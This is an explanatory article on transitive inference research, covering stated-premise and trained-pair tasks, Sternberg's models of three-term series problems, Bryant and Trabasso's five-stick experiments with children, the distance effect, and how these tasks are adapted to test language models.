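# Transitive inference experiments in people and their use in testing language models

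## What transitive inference is and how it is tested

Transitive inference is working out how two things compare from how each compares with something else. Someone who hears that Rosa is taller than Ben, and that Ben is taller than Ivy, can tell that Rosa is taller than Ivy. Psychologists have studied this ability since 1911, in children, adults and many animals. Since 2023, researchers have also given the same kinds of problems to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

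### Orders, premises and distance

Transitive inference works only for transitive relations. A relation is transitive if, whenever x stands in it to y and y stands in it to z, x also stands in it to z. "Taller than" is transitive, but "parent of" is not, since a mother's mother is a grandmother and not a parent. A single exception makes a relation non-transitive, and exceptions are easy to miss. Stony Brook University's course notes *Partial orders* give the example of "sibling of", which looks transitive but fails because John is Mary's sibling and Mary is John's, yet John is not his own sibling.

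A strict order is a transitive relation that runs only one way, so if x outranks y, then y does not outrank x. MathWorld, an online reference work, defines a strict order as total if, for any two different items, one outranks the other. Ordering real people by height can fail this condition because two people may be equally tall. Experimenters nearly always avoid this problem by making up an order with no ties.

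With five items, the premises can be A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E. Each premise concerns an adjacent pair, meaning two items next to each other in the order. These four premises are just enough to determine the full order. A over B and B over C give A over C, adding C over D gives A over D, and adding D over E gives A over E. Without C over D, the premises would give two separate orders, A-B-C and D-E, and would not determine how items in one rank against items in the other.

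A and E are the end items. A wins every comparison it appears in and E loses every one. The symbolic distance between two items is the number of steps from one to the other, which makes it 1 for adjacent items and 4 for A and E. Five items form ten pairs:

| Symbolic distance | Pairs | Pairs with no end item |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the premises) | AB, BC, CD, DE | BC, CD |
| 2 | AC, BD, CE | BD |
| 3 | AD, BE | none |
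| 4 | AE | none |

In a five-item list, BD is the only inferred pair that contains neither end item. Experimenters who use five items rely heavily on it, because people can get AD right just by remembering that A is always the correct choice. Seven-item lists, which are also common, have 21 pairs. Fifteen of these are non-adjacent, and six of those contain neither end item.

### Two kinds of task

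In a stated-premise task, the experimenter tells or shows the participant the premises and then immediately asks the question. The smallest version is the three-term series problem, which has two premises about three items (A over B, B over C) and a question about their order. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Inferior parietal cortex represents relational structures for explicit transitive inference*, showed 30 adults four "larger than" premises about five coloured items, in random order, for ten seconds. The participants then had up to five seconds to say which of two items was larger. The underlying order changed on each of the 128 trials, and participants got no feedback. They were about as accurate on pairs they had never seen as on the premises, but slower to answer.

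In a trained-pair task, the participant learns from feedback instead of stated premises. On each trial, the participant sees two items, picks one and finds out whether the choice was right. After many trials with adjacent pairs, the participant reliably picks A over B, B over C and so on. The experimenter then tests pairs that never came up in training, such as B against D. The items are usually arbitrary pictures. *Discovering Implied Serial Order Through Model-Free and Model-Based Learning* illustrates the method with a list in which a baked potato is the right choice against every other picture, while a fighter plane is right only against a zebra.

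In *Transitive Inference in Humans (Homo sapiens) and Rhesus Macaques (Macaca mulatta)*, Jensen, Alkan and colleagues (2017) tested 33 undergraduates and three monkeys on a variant of this task. Each list had seven pictures, and no participant saw all seven together. The students clicked on a picture and then saw a green check mark or a red X. The monkeys chose by moving their eyes, and a correct choice also earned them water. The students completed 380 trials to learn one list, whereas Xu and colleagues' participants had ten seconds for each new order.

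The two tasks differ in more than pace. In a stated-premise task, the premises settle the answer, because anyone who knows what "larger than" means knows that it is transitive. But a participant who has learned only from right and wrong choices that B wins against C, and C against D, can't be certain that B wins against D. The pictures could work like the game in which rock beats scissors and scissors beat paper, but rock does not beat paper. *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (Geerts, Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about neural networks, programs that learn from examples. A network trained only on adjacent pairs could do just as well in training by memorising them. If it then chooses B over D, that is evidence about how it tends to generalise, and Geerts and colleagues do not call it a capability.

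Some evidence also suggests that people draw on different mental resources for the two tasks. Xu and colleagues treat their task as deliberate reasoning in working memory, the short-term store in which people hold and rearrange information. For the task with trained pairs, they cite earlier findings that people can choose correctly on untaught pairs without being aware that the items form an order. They also cite an experiment with midazolam, a sedative that impairs conscious memory. People who took it before training did better on the untaught pairs, which is hard to explain if those choices depend on consciously recalling the premises. The experiment was small, with eleven people per drug according to *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (Russin, Kim and colleagues, 2026).

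*Towards a resolution of some outstanding issues in transitive research* (Wright, 2020) makes a more direct comparison. Wright showed one group of 7-year-olds two premises, once each, using pairs of real coloured rods. Another group learned four premises over repeated rounds on a computer. Both groups then had to compare the items he labelled B and D. The children with the rods got 76% right and the children at the computer got 56%, where guessing would give 50%. Wright concluded that children solve the trained task through learned associations and the three-item task through analysis. That may be right, but the teaching method probably does not account for the whole gap, because four premises are more to remember than two and the computer group's memory for the premises was much worse.

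The kind of task also does not determine the method a person uses. Xu and colleagues scanned their participants' brains and found that, in the inferior parietal cortex, the activity pattern for a pair such as A and C resembled the pattern for B and D more than the pattern for C and E. They interpret this as a sign that people had combined the separate statements into a single ordered series. If so, people can form a mental line of items after ten seconds of reading, as they might after hundreds of trials with feedback.

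### What experimenters measure

Accuracy is the share of right answers. Response time is how long a participant takes to answer once the question appears. It is more useful than accuracy when errors are rare, as they were for Xu and colleagues. Study time is how long a participant spends on the premises before the question. Xu and colleagues fixed it at ten seconds. When participants set their own pace, a difficult set of premises can increase study time even if accuracy stays the same.

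Researchers now also test machines for two effects found in the human experiments. The premise-order effect is that people do better when each new premise shares an item with those already given (A over B, B over C, C over D) than when they must remember unconnected premises until a later one links them (A over B, C over D, B over C). The distance effect is that people often compare items far apart in a learned order faster or more accurately than neighbouring items, though the pattern can reverse when they have to reason from premises they have just been given. Logic alone predicts neither effect, because the same premises support the same conclusions in any order, and comparing distant items takes more steps of deduction than comparing close ones.

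### Weights, prompts and chains of thought

*Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026) describes a large language model as a neural network that developers train on huge text collections so that it generates text by predicting what comes next. A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a strength called its weight. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, when the network makes mistakes, the training procedure adjusts the weights to improve its performance. Most current language models are transformers, a type of network with a mechanism called attention, which lets it draw on the most relevant parts of its input at each point. After training, the model responds to a user's prompt by adding a word or part of a word, taking the lengthened text as its new input, and repeating this until the answer is complete.

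In-weights learning stores knowledge in those connection strengths during training. In-context learning uses information in the prompt without changing the weights. Türkoğlu illustrates in-context learning with GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. With the same weights, GPT-3 answered 64.3% of a set of trivia questions correctly when its prompt contained no examples and 71.2% when it contained some worked examples. The researchers who ran that test could not tell whether examples in a prompt teach a model something new or help it recognise a kind of task from its training. The same uncertainty applies to any score from a large model on a familiar type of puzzle.

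A chain of thought is intermediate reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. Users first elicited it by putting worked solutions in the prompt, and developers now also train models to produce it unprompted. It helps most with problems that take several steps. Türkoğlu reports that Google's PaLM model went from 17.9% to 56.9% on a test of mathematical word problems when the examples in its prompt spelled out their reasoning. On problems with one arithmetic step, it gained little or did worse. Transitive inference over a long series of premises also takes several steps, and writing out each link helps a model keep track of them. Researchers can also use the amount of reasoning text as a rough counterpart to response time. Russin and colleagues measured how much of it a model needed before its accuracy came close to its best.

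The two ways of learning correspond fairly well to the two kinds of task. Russin and colleagues give two examples. People know straight away that a windmill is bigger than a toaster, though hardly anyone has ever compared them. It takes more effort to work out that Leo is taller than Zoe from three statements: Max is taller than Owen, Owen is taller than Zoe, and Leo is taller than Max. A prompt that contains those three statements and a question is a stated-premise task, and a model has to solve it by in-context learning. The windmill question is more like a trained-pair task, because the relevant knowledge built up over a long period of training, with a correction to the weights after each error, and the question may concern a pair that never came up in training.

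Tests of language models differ from the human experiments in two ways. People in Xu and colleagues' experiment had ten seconds with the premises and then had to remember them, while a model still has the whole prompt available as it writes its answer. A large model also learned about windmills from enormous quantities of text rather than from adjacent pairs, and that text may include the comparison being tested. Outside researchers seldom know what the text contained, so it is hard to tell whether a given answer came from the prompt or from the weights.

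Geerts and colleagues get around this in two ways. They train small transformers from scratch, which lets them control every pair the network receives. They also test existing language models by comparing congruent premises, which agree with real-world knowledge, with incongruent premises, which contradict it. "Windmills are larger than trucks" is congruent and "trucks are larger than windmills" is incongruent. A model that is given the incongruent premise and still answers that windmills are larger has probably relied on its weights and not on the prompt.

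## Three-term series problems, 1911 to 1980

The oldest research on transitive inference used three-term series problems. Cyril Burt, an English psychologist who wrote mental tests for schoolchildren, included them in the reasoning tests he published from 1911 onwards. In one of his items, Tom runs faster than Jim, Jack runs slower than Jim, and the child has to name the slowest. Jean Piaget soon borrowed the problem to study how children think. Most later researchers tested adults, who get nearly every such problem right when they have enough time. So these researchers asked why some versions take adults longer than others, and what the difference shows about how they reach the answer.

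Three-term series problems, also called linear syllogisms, come in many versions because the same order can be described in many ways. "A is taller than B", "B is shorter than A" and "B is not as tall as A" all state the same fact. Either premise can come first, and the question can ask for the tallest or the shortest. The Yale psychologist Robert Sternberg (1978) combined five such choices to make 32 types in *A Proposed Resolution of Curious Conflicts in the Literature on Linear Syllogisms*. All 32 require the same inference, so if some are harder, the cause must be how people handle the wording and arrangement.

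### Competing accounts of the difficulty

Ian Hunter, who timed people's solutions in 1957, thought they put the premises into a standard form, such as "A is taller than B, B is taller than C", before drawing a conclusion. In his account, people convert a premise that states the relation in the opposite direction and swap premises that come in the wrong order, and each of these steps takes time.

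Clinton De Soto, Marvin London and Stephen Handel proposed in 1965 that people picture the items in a line, usually a column with the best or tallest at the top. In their problems, which mainly used "better" and "worse", people gave more correct answers when they could fill the column from the top down and when a premise started at an end of the order and moved inward. For example, "A is better than B" starts with the end item A, while "B is worse than A" starts with the middle item B.

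Janellen Huttenlocher used a slower procedure in 1968. According to Morley's *The Effects of Word Order on Sentence-Pair Comprehension* (1974), she showed the first premise, checked that the participant had understood it, and only then showed the second premise and the question. Participants therefore already had two items in order and needed to place a third. Huttenlocher found this easier when the third item was the grammatical subject of the second premise. If people already know that Mary is older than Joe, "Sam is younger than Joe" is easier than "Joe is older than Sam". She proposed that people imagine moving Sam into position, and that when he is not the subject of the sentence, they first have to turn it round so that he is.

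Herbert Clark argued in *Linguistic processes in deductive reasoning* (1969) that people do not need a picture to solve these problems, and that they rely mainly on the mental operations they use to understand any sentence. One of his three principles is that marked adjectives take longer to store and retrieve. Linguists call "short" marked because "How short is she?" suggests that she is short, while "How tall is she?" is neutral. Another is that people store a comparison as statements about each item, so "John is taller than Mary" leaves both in memory as tall, John more so. The third, congruence, is that people have to reconcile the question with what they stored when the two do not match, as when Mary is in memory as tall and the question asks who is shortest.

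Clark presented the premises and the question in quick succession, with no check in between, and the two procedures gave different results. Morley compared their orders of difficulty with one from his own experiments. In this table the first premise is always "Mary is older than Joe", and 1 marks the easiest version.

| Second premise | Huttenlocher | Clark, "who is oldest?" | Clark, "who is youngest?" | Morley, understanding only |
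|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam is younger than Joe | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Joe is older than Sam | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Sam is older than Mary | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Mary is younger than Sam | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Clark's results fit congruence well. For each question, Sam is the answer in both the easiest and the hardest problem, but his sentence uses the question's adjective in the easiest and the opposite adjective in the hardest. Huttenlocher's results fit her own account. The sentences in the top two rows state the same fact about Sam, as do those in the bottom two, and in each pair the sentence with Sam as its subject was easier. The top two rows are hard to explain by marking alone, because the easier sentence contains the marked word "younger".

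Morley's participants did no reasoning. They read two sentences, tried to memorise eight digits, and then answered a question about one of the sentences. In his first experiment, they were right about the second sentence 87% of the time when it was like "Joe is older than Sam" and 70% of the time when it was like "Sam is older than Mary". He suggested that a sentence is easier to understand when it starts with someone the reader already has in mind, especially the person mentioned last. Only six people took part, though each did hundreds of trials. If the result is sound, Huttenlocher's and Clark's patterns can't simply come from how hard it is to read one sentence after another.

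### One problem through three models

The rival accounts were too loose to predict how long a given problem would take. Sternberg turned them into a spatial model, based on De Soto's and Huttenlocher's ideas, and a linguistic model, based on Clark's, then added a mixed model of his own. In his worked example, the first premise is "C is not as tall as B", the second is "A is not as short as B", and the question asks for the shortest. From tallest to shortest, the order is A, B, C, so the answer is C.

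On the spatial model, a person first ignores each "not". "C is not as tall as B" gives a column with C above B, and "A is not as short as B" gives another with B above A. The second column takes longer because "short" makes the person build from the bottom up. The person then flips both columns to account for the negations, which leaves B above C and A above B. Joining the columns requires finding the shared item, B, which takes extra time because flipping leaves the person at the outer item of each pair instead of at B. The model also adds time because the premise about the two lower items came first, and people prefer to start from the top. The person ends with a single column, with A, B and C from top to bottom, and reads off the bottom item.

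In the linguistic model, the person has no column but, after allowing for the negations, two pairs of statements, "B is the taller, C is tall" and "B is the shorter, A is short". To save room in working memory, the person keeps only the first half of the first pair, "B is the taller". This causes no problem here, because B is the shared item. If the premise had been "B is not as short as C", the person would have kept C and then had to search long-term memory for B. Next, the person looks for someone who is short compared with B but finds nobody, because C is stored as tall, only less tall than B. The person has to rephrase the question as "who is least tall?" to answer C.

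The mixed model combines parts of each. Sternberg, Guyote and Turner (1978), in *Deductive Reasoning*, describe it in ten steps, some of which people can skip on easier problems. The person first turns each premise into statements, as in the linguistic model, and then uses the statements to build two small columns, B above C and A above B. A marked adjective slows both stages. The person finds B and joins the columns, starting with the first premise and finishing with the second, so their attention ends on the top half, A and B. To find the shortest, they have to move down the column to C. Because the statements in memory describe C as tall, the person may stop to reconcile that with "shortest" before answering.

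Sternberg estimated a time for each of these steps by fitting the model to the answers of 18 Yale undergraduates. Every problem takes 4,600 milliseconds for reading, arranging and answering. The example contains "short" twice, once in a premise and once in the question, which adds 357 milliseconds each time, and two negations, which add 127 each. Finding B adds 796, moving to the other half of the column 485, and the check on wording 437. The total is about 7.3 seconds. The students took 7.1 seconds on problems of this type, while the linguistic model gives 6.7 and the spatial model 6.9. The spatial model therefore came slightly closer than the mixed model on this type, but the mixed model fit better over all 32 types combined.

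The spatial model adds time when the lower pair comes first. In the same experiment, with only two premises, Sternberg estimated this added time at 5 milliseconds, with a standard error of 173. He therefore found no sign that people are faster when the upper pair comes first. Whether the answer appeared in the first or second premise mattered far more, as problems with the answer in the first premise took about half a second longer on average.

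In problems with no negations and no "short" in the premises, the faster premise order depended on the question, which students read after the premises. When the question was "who is tallest?", students took 5.2 seconds after "A is taller than B, B is taller than C" and 4.6 seconds when the same premises came in the opposite order. When the question was "who is shortest?", they took 5.1 seconds with the first order and 5.6 with the second. The mixed model explains this by where attention rests after the second premise. The linguistic and spatial models have no such step and do not predict the effect.

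All of these effects are fairly small, because any two premises that determine an order share an item. The larger premise-order effect that psychologists began to report in 1975 requires at least three premises.

### Why laboratories disagreed

By the mid-1970s the data seemed to conflict. Solution times from Hunter, from Potts and Scholz (1975) and from Sternberg's own laboratory favoured the mixed model, while Clark's two data sets from 1969 and one from Keating and Caramazza (1975) favoured the linguistic model. For *Effects of Age and Ability on Syllogistic Reasoning in Early Adolescence*, Keating and Caramazza gave 64 problems to 11- and 13-year-olds and found a large effect of ability but only a marginal effect of age. The theorists' positions had also hardened. Clark (1972) tested the imagery account with tasks in which people placed objects or answered questions, and *Psychological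 Review* printed an exchange, *On reasoning, congruence, and other matters* (Huttenlocher, Higgins and Clark, 1972), in which neither side conceded.

Sternberg noticed that error rates differed across the experiments. His own participants had been wrong on 1% of problems. The rate was 7% for Potts and Scholz and in the experiment where Clark timed his participants, 22% for Keating and Caramazza, and 30% in Clark's other experiment. Hunter had not reported an error rate. Unlike the others, the two experiments with the highest rates had limited people to ten seconds per problem and counted late answers as errors. Sternberg set aside Clark's timed data as probably unreliable because they came from only 13 people, who each gave three answers per problem type, and Clark had discarded the slowest of the three.

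That left several possible explanations for the conflict. People might switch to a linguistic strategy when they hurry or when they face a deadline. Or they might reason the same way in every laboratory, and the conflict might arise because some laboratories fitted models to errors and others to response times.

To separate these, Sternberg told his 18 students to work fast enough to get about 10% wrong. He paid them by error rate, with the top bonus of 50 cents for exactly four mistakes in a block of 40. They averaged 5.9 seconds, compared with 7.0 to 7.5 for earlier groups, and got 7% wrong. The mixed model still explained their times best, so haste alone was not the cause.

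He then rescored the same answers under a range of hypothetical deadlines, counting correct answers given after the deadline as errors. The figures below give R², the share of the variation among the 32 problem types that each model explains.

| What the models had to explain | Counted as errors | Mixed | Linguistic | Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response times | – | .84 | .59 | .61 |
| Errors, 8-second limit | 22% | .80 | .65 | .69 |
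| Errors, 10-second limit | 13% | .45 | .50 | .42 |
| Errors, no limit | 7% | .26 | .39 | .28 |

With an eight-second limit, most of the answers scored as errors were correct but late, so the error score mainly measured time, and the mixed model fitted better. With the ten-second limit that Clark, and Keating and Caramazza, had used, most were wrong answers, and the linguistic model fitted slightly better. The deadline itself didn't determine which model fitted better. When Sternberg fitted the models only to the times above or below each limit, the mixed model did better wherever the models explained a significant share of the variation. The conflict came from treating errors and times as two measures of the same thing.

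Sternberg's explanation for why times and errors differ starts from the linguistic model's memory-saving step, in which the person keeps half of the first premise and drops the rest. If people do this on every problem and later recover what they dropped, the step adds about the same time to each problem, so comparing times does not reveal it. But if the dropped item is the one the premises share, a slip in recovering it gives the wrong middle item and a wrong answer. When Sternberg analysed times and errors together, with the parts of all three models available as predictors, this step was the strongest predictor of the part of the error rate that was unrelated to time.

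Sternberg's explanation is coherent, but he arrived at it after seeing the data, and he had little data on errors. Eighteen students each answered 96 three-term problems and together made about 120 errors (7%), or fewer than four for each problem type. None of them worked under a real deadline. The finding that the three models rank differently on times and on errors is better supported than his explanation for it.

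### What the mixed model left open

Sternberg and colleagues compared how well the three models fit response times in five experiments, including the fast one, with 16 to 54 students in each. The mixed model explained 74% to 88% of the variation, and neither of the others explained more than 69%. It fit best whether the question came before or after the premises, and whether students compared height, speed or quality. The students also took tests of verbal, spatial and abstract reasoning. Those who found the shared item quickly tended to score higher on the spatial and abstract tests but not on the verbal one, while those who were quick at the final check of wording scored higher on the verbal test. One would expect this if finding the shared item uses a mental column and checking the wording uses language. The model also treated handling "not" as a linguistic step, but speed at this step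 was related to spatial and abstract scores, and Sternberg and colleagues concluded that people deal with a negation by flipping the column.

Even so, they did not regard it as the true model. In four of the five experiments, it left more variation unexplained than chance would produce. In some comparisons it also had the advantage of one more adjustable parameter than its rivals, although it still performed better than they did when that parameter was removed.

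Morley pointed out a quicker way to solve these problems that none of the three models describes. A person can glance at both premises, see which name occurs twice and put that one in the middle. Understanding one premise is then enough, since the remaining name must go at the other end. This works because test items always have a definite order. It would fail on "Rosa is taller than Ben; Rosa is taller than Ivy", where the repeated name is an end item and nothing settles the order of Ben and Ivy. Morley doubted that many participants had found the shortcut, because most assume they have to understand both premises. He also thought Huttenlocher's check on the first premise would have discouraged people from using it.

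A model can fit a group's average even if the people in the group use different methods. Sternberg fitted the models to each of his 18 students separately, and the individual results also favoured the mixed model. But in 1980 he and Evelyn Weil reported that the best method for a person depends on their verbal and spatial abilities. They had taught some participants to picture the order and others a shortcut, and had taught a third group no method. Clark and Huttenlocher had argued over how people in general solve the problem, but this result suggests there is no single answer. The mental column has lasted better than the other proposals as a description of what most people do, and in a 1993 review Evans, Newstead and Byrne judged it the best summary of the findings.

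## Testing children with longer series, 1921 to the 1980s

Adults solve nearly all three-term problems, but young children often fail them. Jean Piaget, the Swiss psychologist who borrowed the problem from Burt, wanted to know why. He began this work around 1921 and found that only children over about 7 could solve such problems consistently. *Transitive Inference Formation in Pigeons*, by von Fersen, Wynne and colleagues, quotes one of his problems: Edith is fairer than Suzanne, and Edith is darker than Lili. Who is darkest? The answer is Suzanne.

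He also tested children with objects, which depends less on language. The child sees that stick A is longer than stick B, and then that B is longer than stick C. The experimenter then asks whether A or C is longer, without showing the two side by side. Children began to succeed at this, too, at about 7 or 8.

Piaget concluded that younger children lack the logic to make this inference. In his theory, each comparison starts as a physical action that the child learns to carry out mentally, and the child then has to combine two comparisons into a third (Chapman and Lindenberger, 1992, *Transitivity Judgments, Memory for Premises, and Models of Children's Reasoning*). A child who can do this also understands that the two comparisons make it impossible for C to be the longer stick. A 5-year-old might know both facts about the sticks and still be unable to work out how A compares with C.

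### Why three items are too few

Bryant and Trabasso (1971), in *Transitive Inferences and Memory in Young Children*, argued that a child who can reason may fail Piaget's test because they have forgotten a premise by the time the question comes. They also argued that a child who cannot reason may pass by remembering labels. A child who learns that A is longer than B and that B is longer than C can remember A as "long", C as "short" and B as both, and then pick A over C without thinking about B.

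A fourth item doesn't solve the problem. Four items form six pairs, of which the experimenter teaches three, and the other three (AC, AD and BD) each contain an end item, A or D. With a fifth item, D is no longer at the end, and BD becomes the only untaught pair without an end item. During training, B is shorter than A but longer than C, and D is shorter than C but longer than E. Each has been called long once and short once, so a child can't tell which is longer from the labels alone. In general, a series of n items has (n − 3)(n − 4)/2 untaught pairs with no end item, which is zero for four items and one for five.

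Some researchers still defend the three-item test. Wright and Smailes (2015), in *Factors and processes in children's transitive deductions*, give three reasons to doubt that children pass it by labelling. First, those who proposed the labelling explanation never tested it, and the one developmental study that did found labelling only when the items differed greatly in size. Second, if labels were enough, three-item tests should be easier than the five-item test that replaced them, but children pass them at a later age. Third, well-run experiments present the premise about B and C first half the time, so B gets the label "tall" before A does, which should confuse a child who relies on labels.

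The first of these is the strongest. The second is not a fair comparison, because the five-item test comes with long training on the premises, and Bryant and Trabasso's other complaint was about forgotten premises. The third matters if the child has to pick the tallest of three, but much less if the choice is between A and C, because neither changes its label, whichever premise comes first.

### Five coloured sticks

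Bryant and Trabasso tested children aged 4 to 6, an age at which children typically fail Piaget's test. Gelman (1978) describes the procedure in *Cognitive Development*. The experimenter used five sticks, each of a different colour and length, and showed the children two at a time in a box that hid the lower ends and let the tops stick out to the same height. The children never saw how long the sticks were, so they had to learn which colour went with the longer stick in each pair.

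Training started with A and B, then moved to B and C, C and D, and D and E. Next, the children had to relearn the four pairs presented in random order. They heard whether each choice was right, and training continued until they reached a criterion, which Wright gives as 90% correct. The experimenter then tested all ten pairs without feedback.

The children were right about B and D, which they had never seen together, between 78% (the 4-year-olds) and 92% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Bryant and Trabasso concluded that young children can make transitive inferences, and that children had failed earlier tests because of poor memory rather than poor logic.

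Their main evidence for the part about memory was that children who remembered BC and CD well also tended to do well on BD. They predicted the BD score by multiplying the scores on the two premises. For example, a child who is right 90% of the time on each premise should remember both about 81% of the time, and should score somewhat higher than that on BD because a guess is right half the time when a premise is missing. The actual scores were in this region. But a child who had arranged all five colours in a row would also do well on all three pairs, so the correlation doesn't show whether the children combined two premises when they heard the question.

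### What the training did

The experimenter sometimes asked which stick was longer and sometimes which was shorter. In 1974 Christine Riley and Trabasso studied the use of these comparative terms in training more closely. According to Gelman, asking both questions seems to have helped by making the children notice the relation between the sticks. This makes sense because a child who is always asked "which is longer?" can learn to pick red whenever red appears with blue, without thinking about length. When the question varies, the right answer changes with it, and the child has to remember one stick as longer and the other as shorter.

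Riley and Trabasso also found the training much harder. Bryant and Trabasso had reported that all their groups learned the pairs rapidly, but Riley and Trabasso needed five days and doubted that rapid training was possible. Wright and Smailes say other researchers have found it very difficult to repeat the 1971 result with children of about 4. Older children can struggle too. In Wright's comparison, 7-year-olds who used a computer did worse than those who used real rods. The computer group had a fixed five rounds of training and did not continue to a criterion. Children aged 5 to 10 did better on a new version that gave them more chances to learn the premises without lengthening the training.

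Gelman argues that so much training is more likely to reveal an ability to reason that children already have than to teach them a new one. She cites an experiment by Timmons and Smothergill with kindergarten children who were very poor at arranging six lengths or shades of brightness in order. The children practised judging whether two items were the same or different, and they improved at ordering them, although the practice included no lesson about order and nobody told them whether their judgments were right. Bryant and Trabasso's training gave feedback on every pair, however, so the two kinds of training are only partly comparable.

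### Deduction or a list

A second group of critics accepted that the children chose B but doubted that they had deduced anything. De Boysson-Bardies and O'Regan (1973) tried to extend the labelling account to five items. They proposed that a child labels A "big" and E "little", drops the contradictory labels for B, C and D, and then remembers that B went with the big stick and D with the little one. Harris and Bassett tested this experimentally and found no evidence for it.

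A more successful idea was that children build a mental line of the five colours during training and consult it when questioned. Trabasso agreed. In later studies he and his colleagues found, partly from response times, that both children and adults form such a line, whether the items differ in height, weight, happiness or niceness. He saw no difference in kind between the two age groups. But if children only have to look up B and D on a line, they make no inference when they answer, and Piaget's question was about inference.

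Chapman and Lindenberger report two replies from Trabasso. He thought psychologists should ask how children actually solve these problems, whether or not the result counts as "true" transitive reasoning. He also argued that someone who fits separate pairs into a single line must already have some understanding of transitivity. This second reply is good if the children built the line themselves, because children who put C below B and D below C in the same line are treating the relation as transitive.

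So it matters how much the training helped the children. The first pass went down the series from A to E, with each new pair starting where the last one ended. In 1981 Breslow proposed that children could simply join neighbours in the order they met them. A child could build the right row this way without ever considering that B is both shorter than A and longer than C. The later training in random order does not rule this out, because the child has already seen the pairs in order.

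Other experiments suggested that young children need help of this sort. Kallio (1982) found that they combined premises when the task made the serial order obvious, and Perner and Aebi (1985) found the same when it made the gradation of sizes obvious. Chapman and Lindenberger (1988) found that the position of the sticks could also help. They tested 120 children in the first three years of school with two versions of the task. In the standard version, the experimenter showed the sticks in pairs, and their position did not indicate their length. In the other, the sticks stood in a row from shortest to longest.

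The row version was much easier, and younger children could solve it. When asked to explain their answers, children given the row said things like "A is longer because it's on the right", while children given the standard version referred to B. Longer series made only the standard version harder. Chapman and Lindenberger concluded that children given the row learn a simple rule (further right means longer) and don't need the premises.

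### Memory and logic

Halford and Galloway (1977) and Russell (1981) both found that some children who remembered the premises still gave the wrong answer. Bryant and Trabasso's conclusion that young children fail because they forget the premises was therefore too simple, at least for tests without long training.

Brainerd and Kingma (1984) found that children who remembered the premises were no more likely to get the inference right than children who didn't, both in their own experiments and in their reanalysis of data from the 1977 and 1981 studies. In an informal survey, 71% of developmental researchers had expected memory and inference to be at least moderately related. Brainerd and Kingma proposed that children keep a rough "fuzzy trace" of the series, such as "things get bigger toward the right", and answer from that, so they may forget the exact premises and still get the inference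 right.

Chapman and Lindenberger pointed out that Brainerd and Kingma had used a row of objects arranged by size, so children could answer from position. Brainerd and Valerie Reyna replied that the 1977 and 1981 studies had found the same independence without such a row. They also thought it unfair to count the row against the children, since a person who uses a scratch pad to add up numbers can still add. Chapman and Lindenberger thought the row was more like a pile of objects, which a person can count to get the right total without adding.

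They also had a statistical answer. Suppose some children use the premises to work out how A and C compare, and the rest answer without relying on them. Memory of the premises and correct inference would be perfectly correlated in the first group and unrelated in the second, so a sample containing both groups may show very little correlation overall.

In a made-up example, 20 of 100 children remember the premises, reason from them and answer correctly. The other 80 guess, and 64 of them happen to remember the premises. Half the guesses are right in each case, which gives 32 correct answers among those 64 and 8 among the 16 who don't remember. In total, 52 of the 84 children who remember the premises are right (62%), compared with 8 of the 16 who don't (50%). With so few children in the second group, a difference of this size could easily be due to chance, so a researcher might report that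 memory and reasoning are independent even though a fifth of the children were reasoning from memory.

Chapman and Lindenberger checked this model's assumptions against the standard version of their 1988 tasks and found them reasonable. Their argument weakens the case for independence, but it does not establish how many children reason from the premises. Their standard version also asked only about the first and last items in the series, so a child could have passed it with labels. The evidence against this comes largely from the children's explanations, and Reyna and Brainerd objected that such explanations are a poor guide to how children reached the answer.

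### Where the dispute stands

Wright and Howells (2008), in *Getting One Step Closer to Deduction*, report that over 90% of research on transitive inference since 1971 has used some form of Bryant and Trabasso's task. They also note that almost every kind of animal tested on it has passed, from honey bees to beluga whales, which some researchers explain by simple learning from reward. A child's correct choice of B over D is therefore no longer conclusive evidence of deduction.

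Developmental researchers now disagree mainly about whether the trained task and the three-item task measure the same ability. Bryant in 1998 and Halford and Andrews in 2004 thought they did. Wright thinks they measure two different abilities. One piece of evidence is that scores on his three-item tasks rose with age, while scores on his trained five-item tasks did not. Phillips (2022), in *Transitive inference in non-humans*, lists Halford and colleagues (2014) among those who separate an implicit kind of transitive inference, which animals share, from an explicit kind that appears only in older humans.

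The two camps agree more about age. Both accept that children can deduce the answer by 7 or 8 at the latest, but how much earlier is still in question. The best evidence comes from five-item tasks without training. In one version that Phillips describes, the child sees four small towers of two blocks each, such as green on red and blue on green. The experimenter asks which of two blocks would be higher in a single tower built from all of them. Each trial has new towers, so the child can't build up an order over many trials, and the question leaves out the end blocks. Phillips reports that with short-cuts controlled in this way, the median age of success is about 5, later than Bryant and Trabasso's 4 and well before Piaget's 7. Researchers have reported transitive inference in infants too, but with three items, so the end-item problem applies.

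Memory was only part of the difficulty. Wright and Dowker, in *The role of cues to differential absolute size in children's transitive inferences*, gave 6- and 7-year-olds three-item problems in which the visible sizes of the objects sometimes conflicted with the premises. The two age groups remembered the premises equally well, but the younger children tended to answer from what they could see. Adults also have trouble deducing how B compares with D from four unfamiliar premises. Wright and Howells kept all the premises on the screen so that 58 adults had nothing to memorise, but the adults still found the comparison much harder than earlier research had suggested.

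## How the distance effect was found, 1967 to 1981

Trabasso's evidence that people arrange the items in a mental line came partly from response times, which were shortest for items far apart in the order. Psychologists had already seen this pattern when adults said which of two digits was larger, a task with no premises.

### Digits and remembered sizes

Moyer and Landauer (1967), in *Time required for Judgements of Numerical Inequality*, asked how people decide which of two digits is larger, a task any educated adult gets right. People might have memorized the correct inequality sign for every pair of digits. They might calculate, for example by counting the steps from one digit to the other. Or they might judge digits much as they judge physical quantities such as length. Moyer and Landauer showed people two different digits between 1 and 9 and timed how long they took to choose the larger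 one.

People took longer when the digits were closer together, so 3 and 4 were slower than 3 and 9. Looking up stored pairs would not obviously produce this pattern, and counting the steps between digits should have made 3 and 9 slower. The same pattern appears when people judge which of two lines is longer, since they take more time when the lines are nearly equal. The times for digits also fitted an equation that Welford proposed in 1960 for physical comparisons. Decision time in this equation rises in proportion to log(L/(L − S)), where L is the larger quantity and S the smaller. With natural logarithms, the expression equals 0.12 for 1 and 9 and 2.20 for 8 and 9.

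The equation also fits the finding that small digits are easier to compare than large ones the same distance apart. For example, people compare 2 and 4 more easily than 7 and 9, according to the Psychonomic Society's *More than a line*. The expression comes to 0.69 for the first pair and 1.50 for the second.
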